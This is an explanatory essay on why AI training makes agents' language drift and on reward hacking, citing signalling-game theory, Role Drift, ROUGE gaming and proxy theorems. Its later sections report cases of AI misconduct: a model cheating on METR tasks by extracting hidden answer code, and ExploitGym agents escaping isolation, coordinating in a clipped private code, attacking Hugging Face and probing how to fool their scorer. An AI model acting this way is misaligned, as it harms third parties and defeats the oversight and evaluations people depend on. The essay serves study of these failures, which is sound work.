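The model is also simpler than real training in ways that affect the result. Its agents follow the exact gradient. Real training estimates the gradient from a batch of episodes, so a pair of agents that starts near the dividing line could cross it by chance. Jacob and colleagues stress that their one-parameter agents also have a built-in assumption that different messages should lead to different actions. They prove that sharing the listener between two tasks eliminates the reversal in this game, but leave more complex agents to future work.

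Without that assumption, agents can also fail to develop any code. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) reviews what happens when speakers can ignore what they see and listeners can ignore what they hear. With two equally likely observations, almost every starting point still leads to a perfect code. If one observation is much more likely than the other, the listener may learn to ignore the message and always take the action that suits the common one, so the speaker gains nothing by being informative. With three messages, some starting points lead to codes that use the same message for two observations. These outcomes earn less than a perfect code, so the reward distinguishes informative messages from useless ones, but not equally informative messages from each other.

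### Conventions and cheap talk

The signalling game comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Convention* (1969) tried to explain how words can get their meanings by convention when nobody ever agreed on them. W. V. Quine had objected that people would have needed a language to make the first agreement. David Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement. Drivers care little which side of the road they use, provided everyone uses the same one, and once most people keep to the right, each driver has a reason to do so. He treated the choice of a language as the same kind of problem.

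In the foreword to Lewis's book, Quine took "a certain indifference" to be the keynote of convention: "the syllable 'big' could have meant 'small' for all we care". Lewis built this indifference into his definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he counts a regularity in people's behaviour as a convention only if there is an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer to follow if nearly everyone else did. In the game with two messages, that alternative is the reversed code.

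In Lewis's model, people choose their words rationally and each knows what the others know, but agents in training don't have to reason about each other. According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Skyrms replaced the model's rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. Skyrms points out that his equations for evolution also describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning, and he concludes that the meaning of the signals is "purely conventional".

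*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a simple version of the learning process with urns. The speaker has an urn for each observation, containing balls that stand for messages, and the listener has an urn for each message, containing balls that stand for actions. Each agent draws a ball to decide what to do and, if the two succeed, adds more balls of the kind it drew. A pairing that happens to succeed early therefore becomes more likely later, whatever the message means in English.

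Economists study a related class of messages called cheap talk. These messages aren't binding and can't be verified, and they affect the payoffs only through what the listener does. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender gives a signal to a receiver, whose action determines the welfare of both. The messages Facebook's bots exchanged before their final statements of the split fit this description well.

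In the game of shapes and buttons, the two agents want the same thing. Crawford and Sobel's model allows their interests to differ, in which case the sender may do best to be vague. Under standard assumptions, Crawford and Sobel find that in equilibrium (when neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone) the sender divides the range of possible facts into parts and in effect reports only which part the truth lies in. A bot that values the book at 6 might convey only that it values the book highly. A designer who wants precise or candid messages should therefore test for those properties separately, since agents can speak perfect English and still withhold information the designer wants.

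### What breaks the tie in practice

Real channels lack the symmetry that the proof requires, partly because many systems limit or penalise message length. Skyrms's examples show that a penalty doesn't always break the tie. If one of two signals carries a penalty and the two observations are equally likely, both codes use that signal half the time and lose the same amount of reward. Suppose instead that one observation has a probability of ⅓ and the penalty is 0.3. A code that reserves the penalised signal for the rarer observation loses 0.1 on average, while the swapped code loses 0.2. With a length penalty, the reward will favour English only if English happens to have short words for the common cases.

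Agents may keep using a code even when the reward penalizes it. In another of Skyrms's examples, the speaker loses 0.3 whenever it uses the "wrong" signal for what it sees, so the reversed code incurs the penalty every time. The reversed code is still stable. A speaker that switched to the correct signals alone would save 0.3 but lose the whole payoff of 1, because its listener would misunderstand it every time. David Lewis makes the same point about traffic police. Even if they fined people for driving on the left, he would do it if everyone else did. A paired-episode test on a reward that penalizes odd language would correctly show that English earns more, but two agents that already share a private code might still keep it.

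A listener that already knows English and can't change breaks the tie more firmly. The relabelling proof works only if both agents adopt the new labels. If only the speaker does, the reward in the game with two messages falls from 1 to 0. *Reasoning in Reference Games* describes such games, where signals have conventional meanings from the start. In Jacob and colleagues' equations, if the listener's probability of reading a message correctly is fixed at 0.6, the speaker's probability of following English rises steadily to 1 from any starting point, including 0.3. But the expected reward stops at 0.6, because the fixed listener still misreads four messages in ten.

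Pretraining favours English without changing the reward. All the relabelled codes earn the same reward, but a model trained on human text starts very close to English and very far from nearly all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument among philosophers, several of whom now hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees. On one such view, how arbitrary a convention is depends on how likely it is to arise and then to last. Pretraining makes English the likely starting point but doesn't guarantee that the model will keep using it.

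## What changes the language when the reward is indifferent

An indifferent reward doesn't push a model away from English, so if the model's language changes, something else in the training caused it. The cause may be the way the procedure assigns credit, the randomness it uses to find new behaviour, or a listener that is learning at the same time. Sometimes the odd messages turn out to get more reward than the ordinary ones, which means the reward was not indifferent in practice.

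### Permission without a push

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that an outcome-only reward sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift. They measure drift by KL divergence, which grows as the model gives less probability to text that people would write. The expected reward is the model's chance of reaching the right answer, summed over every chain of thought it might write:

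expected reward = Σ P(chain of thought) × P(right answer | chain of thought)

If two chains of thought lead to the right answer equally often, training can move any amount of probability from one to the other without changing the expected reward. For example, if people would solve a problem in plain English 99% of the time and in garbled notes 1% of the time, and a model gets the right answer 90% of the time after either, the model will be right 90% of the time whatever mix of the two it uses.

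| Model's probability of plain English | Expected reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 4.50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9 | 13.62 |

The values in the last column can grow without limit. Supervised fine-tuning on the English solutions would prevent this, because the loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The loss is 0.01 in the first row and 13.8 in the last, so a run that keeps reducing the loss can't end up in the last row.

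The theorem is about what could happen. Its definition of a training run includes any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, even sequences that no real algorithm would produce. Sullivan and Koller accept that outcome-only reward doesn't cause drift by itself, and they cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from.

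### Credit for useless words

Methods for training several language models together can credit useful and useless words alike, as the basic policy gradient does. *Stronger Together* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats an agent's whole message as one action with one advantage.

The earlier batch of four negotiations had advantages of +3, +1, 0 and −4. If a meaningless word appears in one of them at random, its expected credit is zero, but its actual credit is one of those four numbers, whose typical size is about 2.5. If the word gets +3, it becomes more common, and the next batch starts from that higher frequency.

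Random credits partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of batches. If the word appears once in each of 100 batches, its random credits add up to about 25 in either direction. A word whose episodes average half a point above the baseline gains 50 over the same batches. After 10,000 batches, the totals are about 250 from luck and 5,000 from the advantage. Luck can therefore start a change in the language, but over a long run even a small consistent advantage matters much more.

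A chance shift away from English can also be hard to reverse. Training uses the model's own outputs, so it has few chances to reinforce an English phrase that has become rare.

### Randomness in what the model tries

Training can reward an odd word only after the model writes it. How often the model writes odd words depends on the sampling temperature, T. Before drawing each token, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, higher temperatures make rare tokens more likely, and lower temperatures make them less likely.

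Raising the sampling temperature can sharply increase the chance of drawing an odd token. Suppose a model gives one sensible word a probability of 0.999 and divides the remaining 0.001 equally among 10,000 odd tokens. The chance of drawing one of the odd tokens is about 4% at a temperature of 1.3 and about 18% at 1.5.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, an autumn 2025 project from the research programme SPAR, tested this on small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for randomness, several runs kept or improved their accuracy while producing more and more nonsense tokens. At 1.3, or without the bonus, little or no nonsense appeared.

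In one example, the model has to work out how long Carrie must babysit to afford a phone. It correctly subtracts her $240 trade-in from the $800 price and divides the remaining $560 by $80 a week. Fragments of Korean, Thai and computer code appear between these steps. The researchers found readable reasoning of this kind in nearly all their samples and concluded that the model had learned to ignore the nonsense. They didn't test this by removing the nonsense and measuring accuracy again.

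The bonus complicates the result because it directly rewards the model for spreading its probabilities over many tokens, so the reward isn't indifferent to gibberish. The researchers multiplied the entropy, a measure of that spread, by 0.005 and summed it over the whole text. A position where 20 tokens are equally likely has an entropy of about 3, so 67 such positions would add about 1 to the reward, as much as a correct answer usually earns.

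Better evidence comes from training without the bonus on about 64,000 problems from Big-Math, a larger and more varied collection. Models trained at a temperature of 1.5 again learned to write some nonsense, and they still wrote it when the researchers sampled from them at a temperature of 1. Most of the nonsense replaced filler, as in "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees". The researchers don't know why the bonus seemed necessary on GSM8K but not on Big-Math.

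Another experiment rewarded drift itself by turning the KL penalty into a bonus for departing from the original model. The models often solved the problem in normal English and then added hundreds of repeated symbols, which was an easy way to earn the bonus. But at a sampling temperature of 0.3, where the models rarely tried anything unusual, the bonus had little effect, and their output often stayed fully legible even after two passes through the training data.

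A tight length limit did not produce the compressed code the researchers had hoped for. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that fell as its response moved away from a target number of tokens. With a target of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped reasoning and guessed. In one problem, a runner finishes 200 metres in 18 seconds, 7 seconds ahead of a rival. The model wrote twice that the winning distance was 14 metres, when the correct answer is 56, and padded the rest of its response. When the researchers lowered the target gradually, responses fell to about 180 tokens and accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text was still generally legible.

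One reader commented that forcing a model to write *more* had produced strange language. The model was doing poorly on forecasting questions, and a penalty for straying from about 1,000 tokens seemed to make it pad its reasoning. The reader had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote.

These experiments used small models, and the runs that produced the most nonsense used temperatures that the researchers call somewhat unrealistic. The experiments show that random exploration can introduce odd tokens and that training can retain them, but not that a model learns to reason in those tokens. The researchers think longer training might lead to that.

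### Tasks the model can't solve yet

Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift comes mainly from tasks the model can't already solve, because training then has to produce new behaviour, and new ways of writing may come with it. If the model can already solve a task, training only has to make its existing good answers more frequent.

Researchers tested this by training three small models on GSM8K, both with an outcome-only reward and by imitating written solutions, with five runs of each combination. Before training, the Qwen model got 61% of the problems right, counting its first and last answers together, but it often kept going and invented more questions. About two-thirds of its gain from reward training came from learning to stop. The Llama and Gemma models had to learn much more, starting at 8% and 3% on the same count and reaching 23% and 12%.

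To test legibility, the researchers had three other models guess the final answer from parts of each chain of thought, without seeing the question. By this test, reward-trained Llama and Gemma were less legible than the versions trained by imitation, even among versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but Qwen was the only model that could already do the task, so something else about Qwen could explain its result.

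The Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions. Models with the same starting point and training data, but different random seeds, were worse at following each other after reward training than after imitation, as one would expect if the new language depends partly on chance. But chance isn't the only influence. In the SPAR project, the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in many independent runs, perhaps because they were easy to reach from the original model.

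### A listener that learns too

A listener that is still learning can adapt to odd text until the text no longer lowers the reward, unlike the fixed listener described earlier. The high-temperature runs show this within a single model. Once the model had learned to continue its arithmetic after writing nonsense, the nonsense barely affected its score.

Neural networks can also develop a code without knowing any language, as the agents in Skyrms's signalling games do. In a 2018 experiment described by Sullivan and Koller, Mordatch and Abbeel trained simple neural networks from scratch, with no knowledge of English, to achieve goals together. The agents could send only abstract symbols, but they learned to combine them in language-like ways. The experiment shows that a reward for joint success can be enough to create a code.

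According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a limited or resource-intensive channel leads agents to transmit only the distinctions their partners need. It also notes that agents that start with human language can drift from it, as in a translation experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) reports that training groups of agents for task reward frequently produces private protocols, and that attempts to translate these back into natural language are unreliable. Both papers draw on earlier research for these claims.

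Developers now train groups of large language models in a similar way, and the agents can become highly dependent on each other. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a planning agent and a tool-using agent must find a path across a grid. Agents trained separately and then paired solved 16% of the puzzles, while agents trained together solved 96%. When the researchers swapped the two models' jobs, success fell to 6%.

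That collapse shows that the agents specialised, but it isn't evidence of a private code, because a planner doing the tool agent's job could fail even if both agents wrote perfect English. Pairing a planner from one training run with a tool agent from another would be a better test. Zhao and colleagues examined the agents' dialogues and describe how they cooperated, but didn't measure whether the messages had drifted from human language.

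In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents to write summaries, article introductions and computer programs. They set the KL penalty to zero to let the agents move further from the original model. In the coding task, one agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main function. The two don't communicate directly, so there are no messages to check for language drift.

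For the writing tasks, Liu and colleagues did score the text itself, on its length, the overlap between the two agents' vocabularies, and the number of transition words such as "therefore". None of these measures how close the text is to ordinary English, and two agents that adopted the same strange vocabulary could still score well on overlap. Both papers report large improvements on their tasks, but we can't tell from those improvements whether the agents' language stayed normal.

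### When the unintended message earns more

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, found a case where a message unwanted by the system's designers clearly raised the reward. Their system has two models. The decomposer, with 7 billion parameters, reads a question and some supporting passages and splits the question into simpler ones. The solver, with only 0.5 billion, answers these in order, and the reward depends on whether the last answer is right.

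The decomposer's instructions told it not to put answers into its questions. It was supposed to write "What is the population of #1?", where #1 stands for the solver's first answer, instead of "What is the population of Nepal?". During training it broke this rule increasingly often. When given a question about which other county borders the one containing Imperial, it first asked where Imperial, Texas, is. It then asked about "Pecos County, Texas", which it had found in the passages, instead of leaving that step to the solver.

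Over ten passes through the training data, accuracy rose from about 0.24 to 0.55, and the share of sub-questions containing such answers rose from 0.14 to 0.60. The share tripled in a single pass after the fourth. Cao and colleagues call this Role Drift, meaning that a module stops doing its assigned job while the system's score holds steady or improves.

Planting answers raised the average reward because the small solver often failed the abstract questions but could copy a planted answer. A paired-episode test that kept the final answer fixed would have missed this effect and shown a tie.

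Their second system answers yes-or-no questions. One model writes a search query, a fixed program retrieves a passage, and another model, the reader, is supposed to answer from that passage. Because the search sometimes finds the wrong passage, the reader can often do better by answering from what it learned in training.

Cao and colleagues altered the passages to see which source the reader used. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passages put both in California, while the altered ones put Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that follows the passages should switch from yes to no. The researchers report that accuracy on altered passages fell from 0.86 to 0.54 during training, although their results table gives 0.589 near the end. A reader that ignored the passages would score 0.506, and would also miss real changes when someone updated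 the documents.

### Holding a module to its role

The remedy that Cao and colleagues propose, Role Anchor, penalises a module when its role instructions stop having their original effect. At each position in the text, the program compares the probability of a token under the role prompt with its probability under a neutral prompt that leaves out the key instructions:

effect(token) = log P(token | role prompt) − log P(token | neutral prompt)

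It calculates this for the five most likely tokens and subtracts their average, so that only differences between tokens count. It then does the same with a frozen copy of the model from before reward training. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two sets of effects, and the procedure maximises

reward − λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, with only two tokens, "#1" and "Nepal", the role prompt might raise the probability of "#1" from 0.3 to 0.6 before training and lower that of "Nepal" from 0.4 to 0.1. The effects are 0.69 and −1.39, or +1.04 and −1.04 after subtracting their average. If each token has the same probability under both prompts after training, the effects are zero and the penalty is 1.04², or about 1.08. If the role prompt still doubles the probability of "#1" and cuts that of "Nepal" to a quarter, the penalty is zero, even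 if both probabilities have changed. This leaves the module some freedom to improve at its task.

The penalty restored the intended behaviour in both systems, but it also reduced accuracy. The figures are averages over three runs near the end of training.

| Measure | No penalty | Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer system: accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Sub-questions containing an answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |
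| Reader system: accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Accuracy on altered passages | 0.589 | 0.869 |

In the decomposer system, training improved accuracy by 0.310 without the penalty and by 0.057 with it. Cao and colleagues calculate that the penalty removed 86% of the gain, give or take 19 points across the runs, and conclude that most of the apparent learning came from planting answers. That may be an overestimate, because the penalty discourages any change in the effect of the role prompt, including changes that might produce better sub-questions.

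To show that the penalty doesn't simply suppress learning, the researchers compared the changes to the decomposer's parameters with the direction in which it had drifted. The alignment was +0.50 without the penalty and close to zero (−0.06) with it. But successive changes to the penalised decomposer also had little in common with each other, as we would expect if it was learning very little.

A weaker penalty may do less harm. In a comparison of penalty strengths, the mildest raised the reader system's accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41 and improved its use of evidence. However, the system without a penalty did much worse here than in the main results, and the researchers tested it on only 176 questions, so the improvement needs confirmation.

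Role Anchor also depends on the role prompt affecting the model's behavior before training. At that stage, the decomposer put answers into 13% of its sub-questions under the role prompt and 21% under the neutral one, and the penalty can preserve only that difference. Role Anchor requires access to the model's parameters and word probabilities, so developers can't use it on a model they reach only through another company's interface.

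Role Drift shows that unwanted content can earn more reward, but it doesn't show that strange wording can, because the decomposer's planted answers were in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller prove more generally that any limit on language drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. But their definition of drift covers the final answer as well as the chain of thought, so a model counts as having drifted even if it only becomes surer of the right answer than people are. They argue that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that writes the reasoning people would write and then gives the right answer must have changed what that reasoning means. The model might instead have stopped using the reasoning, and in either case the wording could stay the same.

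### Conditions that make drift likely

A designer should expect the language to change if several of these conditions hold:

- The reward depends only on the result, and no KL penalty or supervised training keeps the text close to human language.
- The training uses a high sampling temperature or rewards randomness.
- The listener is also learning, or the model is the only reader of its own text.
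- The task requires behaviour that the original model rarely produces.
- An unintended message gets better results, for instance because the listener is too weak to do its own part of the work.

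## Objectives that favour means nobody intended

Cao and colleagues' decomposer planted answers, and Facebook's bots feigned interest in items, because this earned them more reward. The same failure, in which unintended behaviour scores higher than intended behaviour, has occurred in a boat race, in news summaries and in tests of recent AI agents.

### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted it to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

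Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored, on average, 20% higher than human players. The fault was obvious to anyone watching the boat but did not show in the score.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, one given for steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they are potential-based. A potential-based scheme assigns a value to each position and gives the agent the change in value as its reward when it moves. If later rewards are not discounted, the gains and losses cancel when the agent returns to its starting point, so a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing.

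*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple model, that even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep an agent at that step indefinitely. Suppose the final goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent can reach it only once every 50 steps, for an average of 2 per step. If the designer also gives a reward of 5 for every step spent at an intermediate goal, the agent gets more reward by staying there forever. Similarly, a small bonus for every polite message could lead a negotiating agent to prolong the talks indefinitely if nothing limits their length.

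### Summaries that scored best and read worst

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a neural network to summarise news articles. They wanted summaries that were relevant and readable. Their reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. Unlike the payment for a deal, this reward depends directly on the text.

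The researchers compared a model trained by imitation, a version trained further on the reward alone, and a version trained on both objectives. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which system had written it. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
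| Imitation | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Overlap reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the worst readability. One of its summaries, about the racing driver Jenson Button, begins with two good sentences and ends "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

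Paulus and colleagues found that short, broken sentences near the end were the most common fault. They don't explain why such fragments earn reward, but the usual formula for overlap suggests an answer:

score = 2 × matching words / (length of summary + length of human version)

Suppose a 48-word summary shares 20 words with a 50-word human version. It scores 40/98, or 0.408. One more matching word raises the score to 42/99, or 0.424, while one more non-matching word lowers it only to 40/99, or 0.404. The gain is about four times the loss, so adding a word raises the expected score if it has more than about a one-in-five chance of matching. Words such as "in" and "and" could often meet that threshold, even though ROUGE-L requires matching words to be in the right order.

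The researchers expected that a model might game the overlap score, so they asked people to rate the summaries. They also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), a later paper on the same task, left the reward-only model's scores out of its comparison because the summaries were hard to read.

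### A learned score for helpfulness

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a second model to score it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reward model that scores helpfulness. It was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and an earlier DeepSeek model had compared each pair four times with the answers in random order. The company kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, and it balanced the lengths of the better and worse answers so that the reward model wouldn't favour long ones.

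DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps "may lead to reward hacking". A figure in the supplement to its paper shows the reward rising while the model's performance on a separate coding test falls. For mathematics and code, the company avoided learned reward models because it had found them easy to exploit in long training runs.

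Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier research, where the proxy and the true reward first rise together and then the true reward suddenly collapses. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Agreement between a score and the designer's judgement early in training is weak evidence that they will still agree later.

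### Cheating in a test of ability

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into a similar problem when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR wanted to know whether the model could solve the tasks within the rules, but a submission can also pass by other means. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats those runs:

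| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR believes the model isn't significantly ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results and the general trend. It also warns that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats.

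OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. The model wasn't learning during these tests. But if a developer trained a model on the same tasks and rewarded every pass, successful cheating would earn full reward and become more frequent.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to obtain a hidden string, called a flag, by using one specified flaw in a program. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited this way. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

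OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but after reading the benchmark's paper, they expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation lists other reasons the agents gave, including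 searching for solutions to particular tasks.

This account of the agents' motives comes from about 1,300 transcripts that include their chains of thought. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the incident can't be traced to any particular reward.

The messages were mostly in clipped English. The agents posted them as directory names in a shared store, so each message was a string of words joined by underscores, usually beginning with "zz". The first message on the main board asked for help and ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that no other part of the program used the flaw's output and the agent wanted suggestions. Other agents soon copied the format and added labels for questions and answers, addresses for replies, and commands such as HOLD and VETO.

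Some of these conventions took several attempts to catch on. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox directory for its messages, but nobody used it. Another agent had the same idea a few hours later because the main list was too crowded, and this time the practice spread. Agents also gave ordinary words special meanings. A "poisoned" agent, for instance, was one that had already seen a flag it wasn't supposed to have.

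The investigators found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context, but they could sort about 63,000 of them by type using simple text patterns. They didn't measure how far the messages had moved from ordinary English. The change may not be language drift, because that happens during training, whereas these conventions spread within days as agents read and copied each other's messages. The use of directory names probably explains much of the clipped style.

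### What happens to an attribute left out of the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study when an incomplete score must eventually lead to a bad result. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The designer cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- The attributes compete for a limited resource.
- The score depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them.
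- The agent keeps improving the score until it is as high as the resource allows.

For example, suppose an agent has 100 tokens for a message and divides them between facts its partner needs and explanation for a human reader. The designer values the message at √facts + √explanation, so each extra token of either kind adds less than the one before, but the score counts only the facts.

| Tokens of facts (the score) | Tokens of explanation | Value to the designer |
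|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 84 | 16 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The designer benefits slightly at first, then loses as the agent keeps optimizing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible level. If any explanation were left, the agent could replace it with facts and raise the score.

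A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires that any sufficiently large change to the world be either impossible or undesirable, and that some attribute left out of the score be able to fall far enough. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only two of these in the score. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

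Whether these results apply to language depends on whether keeping text readable lowers the score an agent can reach. A private code that only relabels English frees no resources, so the theorems don't predict that an agent will adopt one. If the reward penalises length, explanations and even small grammatical words compete with useful content. But training may not find the best trade-off in practice. Under SPAR's tight length limit, the model mostly guessed.

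Readability also has a minimum, since a text that nobody can follow can't become less readable. An unlimited loss would have to come from the consequences of unreadable messages, such as mistakes that people miss.

Two remedies follow from the model. If the agent can hold the missing attributes constant, any gain in a suitable score is also a gain for the designer. Alternatively, the designer can change the score as conditions change. In the example, an extra token of facts is worth more than an extra token of explanation until there are 50 of each, so the designer could reward facts up to that point and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated adjustments such as this work if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react. Facebook's researchers did something similar informally by stopping the runs that had drifted and changing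 the training.

### Why an unhackable proxy is rare

Skalse and colleagues' result that almost every proxy is hackable relies on an agent being able to mix behaviours, and doesn't assume that attributes compete for a resource. To illustrate this with the earlier tie between English and a private code, we can add a policy that never reaches a deal and one that uses English but fails to reach a deal one time in ten.

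| Policy | Average reward | Designer's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| English, always a deal | 7 | 10 |
| Private code, always a deal | 7 | 4 |
| Never a deal | 0 | 0 |
| English, a deal 90% of the time | 6.3 | 9 |

With only the first three policies, the reward never reverses the designer's ranking. Adding the fourth makes the reward hackable, because it scores the private code above slightly unreliable English, while the designer prefers the English. Small failure rates are normal because language models sample their words. A reward that scores perfect English and a perfect code equally can therefore still score the code above the English a model actually produces.

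Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem applies to any set that includes a full region of the space of possible policies, however small. Both the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones include such a region, so lowering the sampling temperature doesn't avoid the problem either.

For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues claimed that some useful unhackable proxy always exists, as long as at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim by adding a condition. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on a straight line. A list of two policies shows why, since two points always lie on a line. If the designer prefers one of them, a proxy can only rank the two the same way,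 reverse the order, or give both the same score, which provides no guidance.

The general theorem may not strictly apply to a real language model. The space of all policies has separate dimensions for every possible preceding text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion texts of three tokens. A model with a trillion parameters can't vary its behaviour independently after each of these texts, so the policies it can express don't fill a region of that space. But the reversal in the table requires only a few simple policies, and a language model could plausibly learn all of them.

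A hackable proxy also won't necessarily lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts valuable behaviours that earn little reward and that training would probably never find. Their example is an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier to apply. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and reward hacking occurs only if training on that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. For a language model, the natural base policy is the reference model, the frozen copy from before reward training. If we take the human ratings as the true reward, the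 summariser also meets this definition, because people rated its summaries as less readable and less relevant than those of the imitation model it started from.

### When a fuller reward is enough

A fuller reward would probably have fixed the boat race, because the researchers wanted the boat to finish quickly and a program can easily measure that. Adding a finishing bonus to the existing points would have worked only if the bonus exceeded what the boat could gain by staying in the lagoon. OpenAI also suggested having the agent learn from human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, and thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough.

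Adding an objective for language fixed the summaries. The model trained on both imitation and overlap produced the most readable and relevant summaries of the three, though it scored 1.3 ROUGE-1 points lower than the reward-only model. The overlap score couldn't have shown this improvement, so the researchers still needed human ratings to confirm it.

The helpfulness reward needed an independent measure because its errors came from a learned judge, and changing the weight of that judge's score wouldn't show where it was wrong. DeepSeek-AI limited the damage by keeping that part of the training short. In METR's tests, a pass doesn't show how the model achieved it. Adding more hidden tests might only give a model more to extract, so METR also had to look for cheating in the runs.

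A stricter scorer might not have helped much with the ExploitGym agents. They already expected a scorer that would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to fool it. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away one of their main reasons to cheat. Keeping the agents apart required computer security, which no change to the score could have provided.

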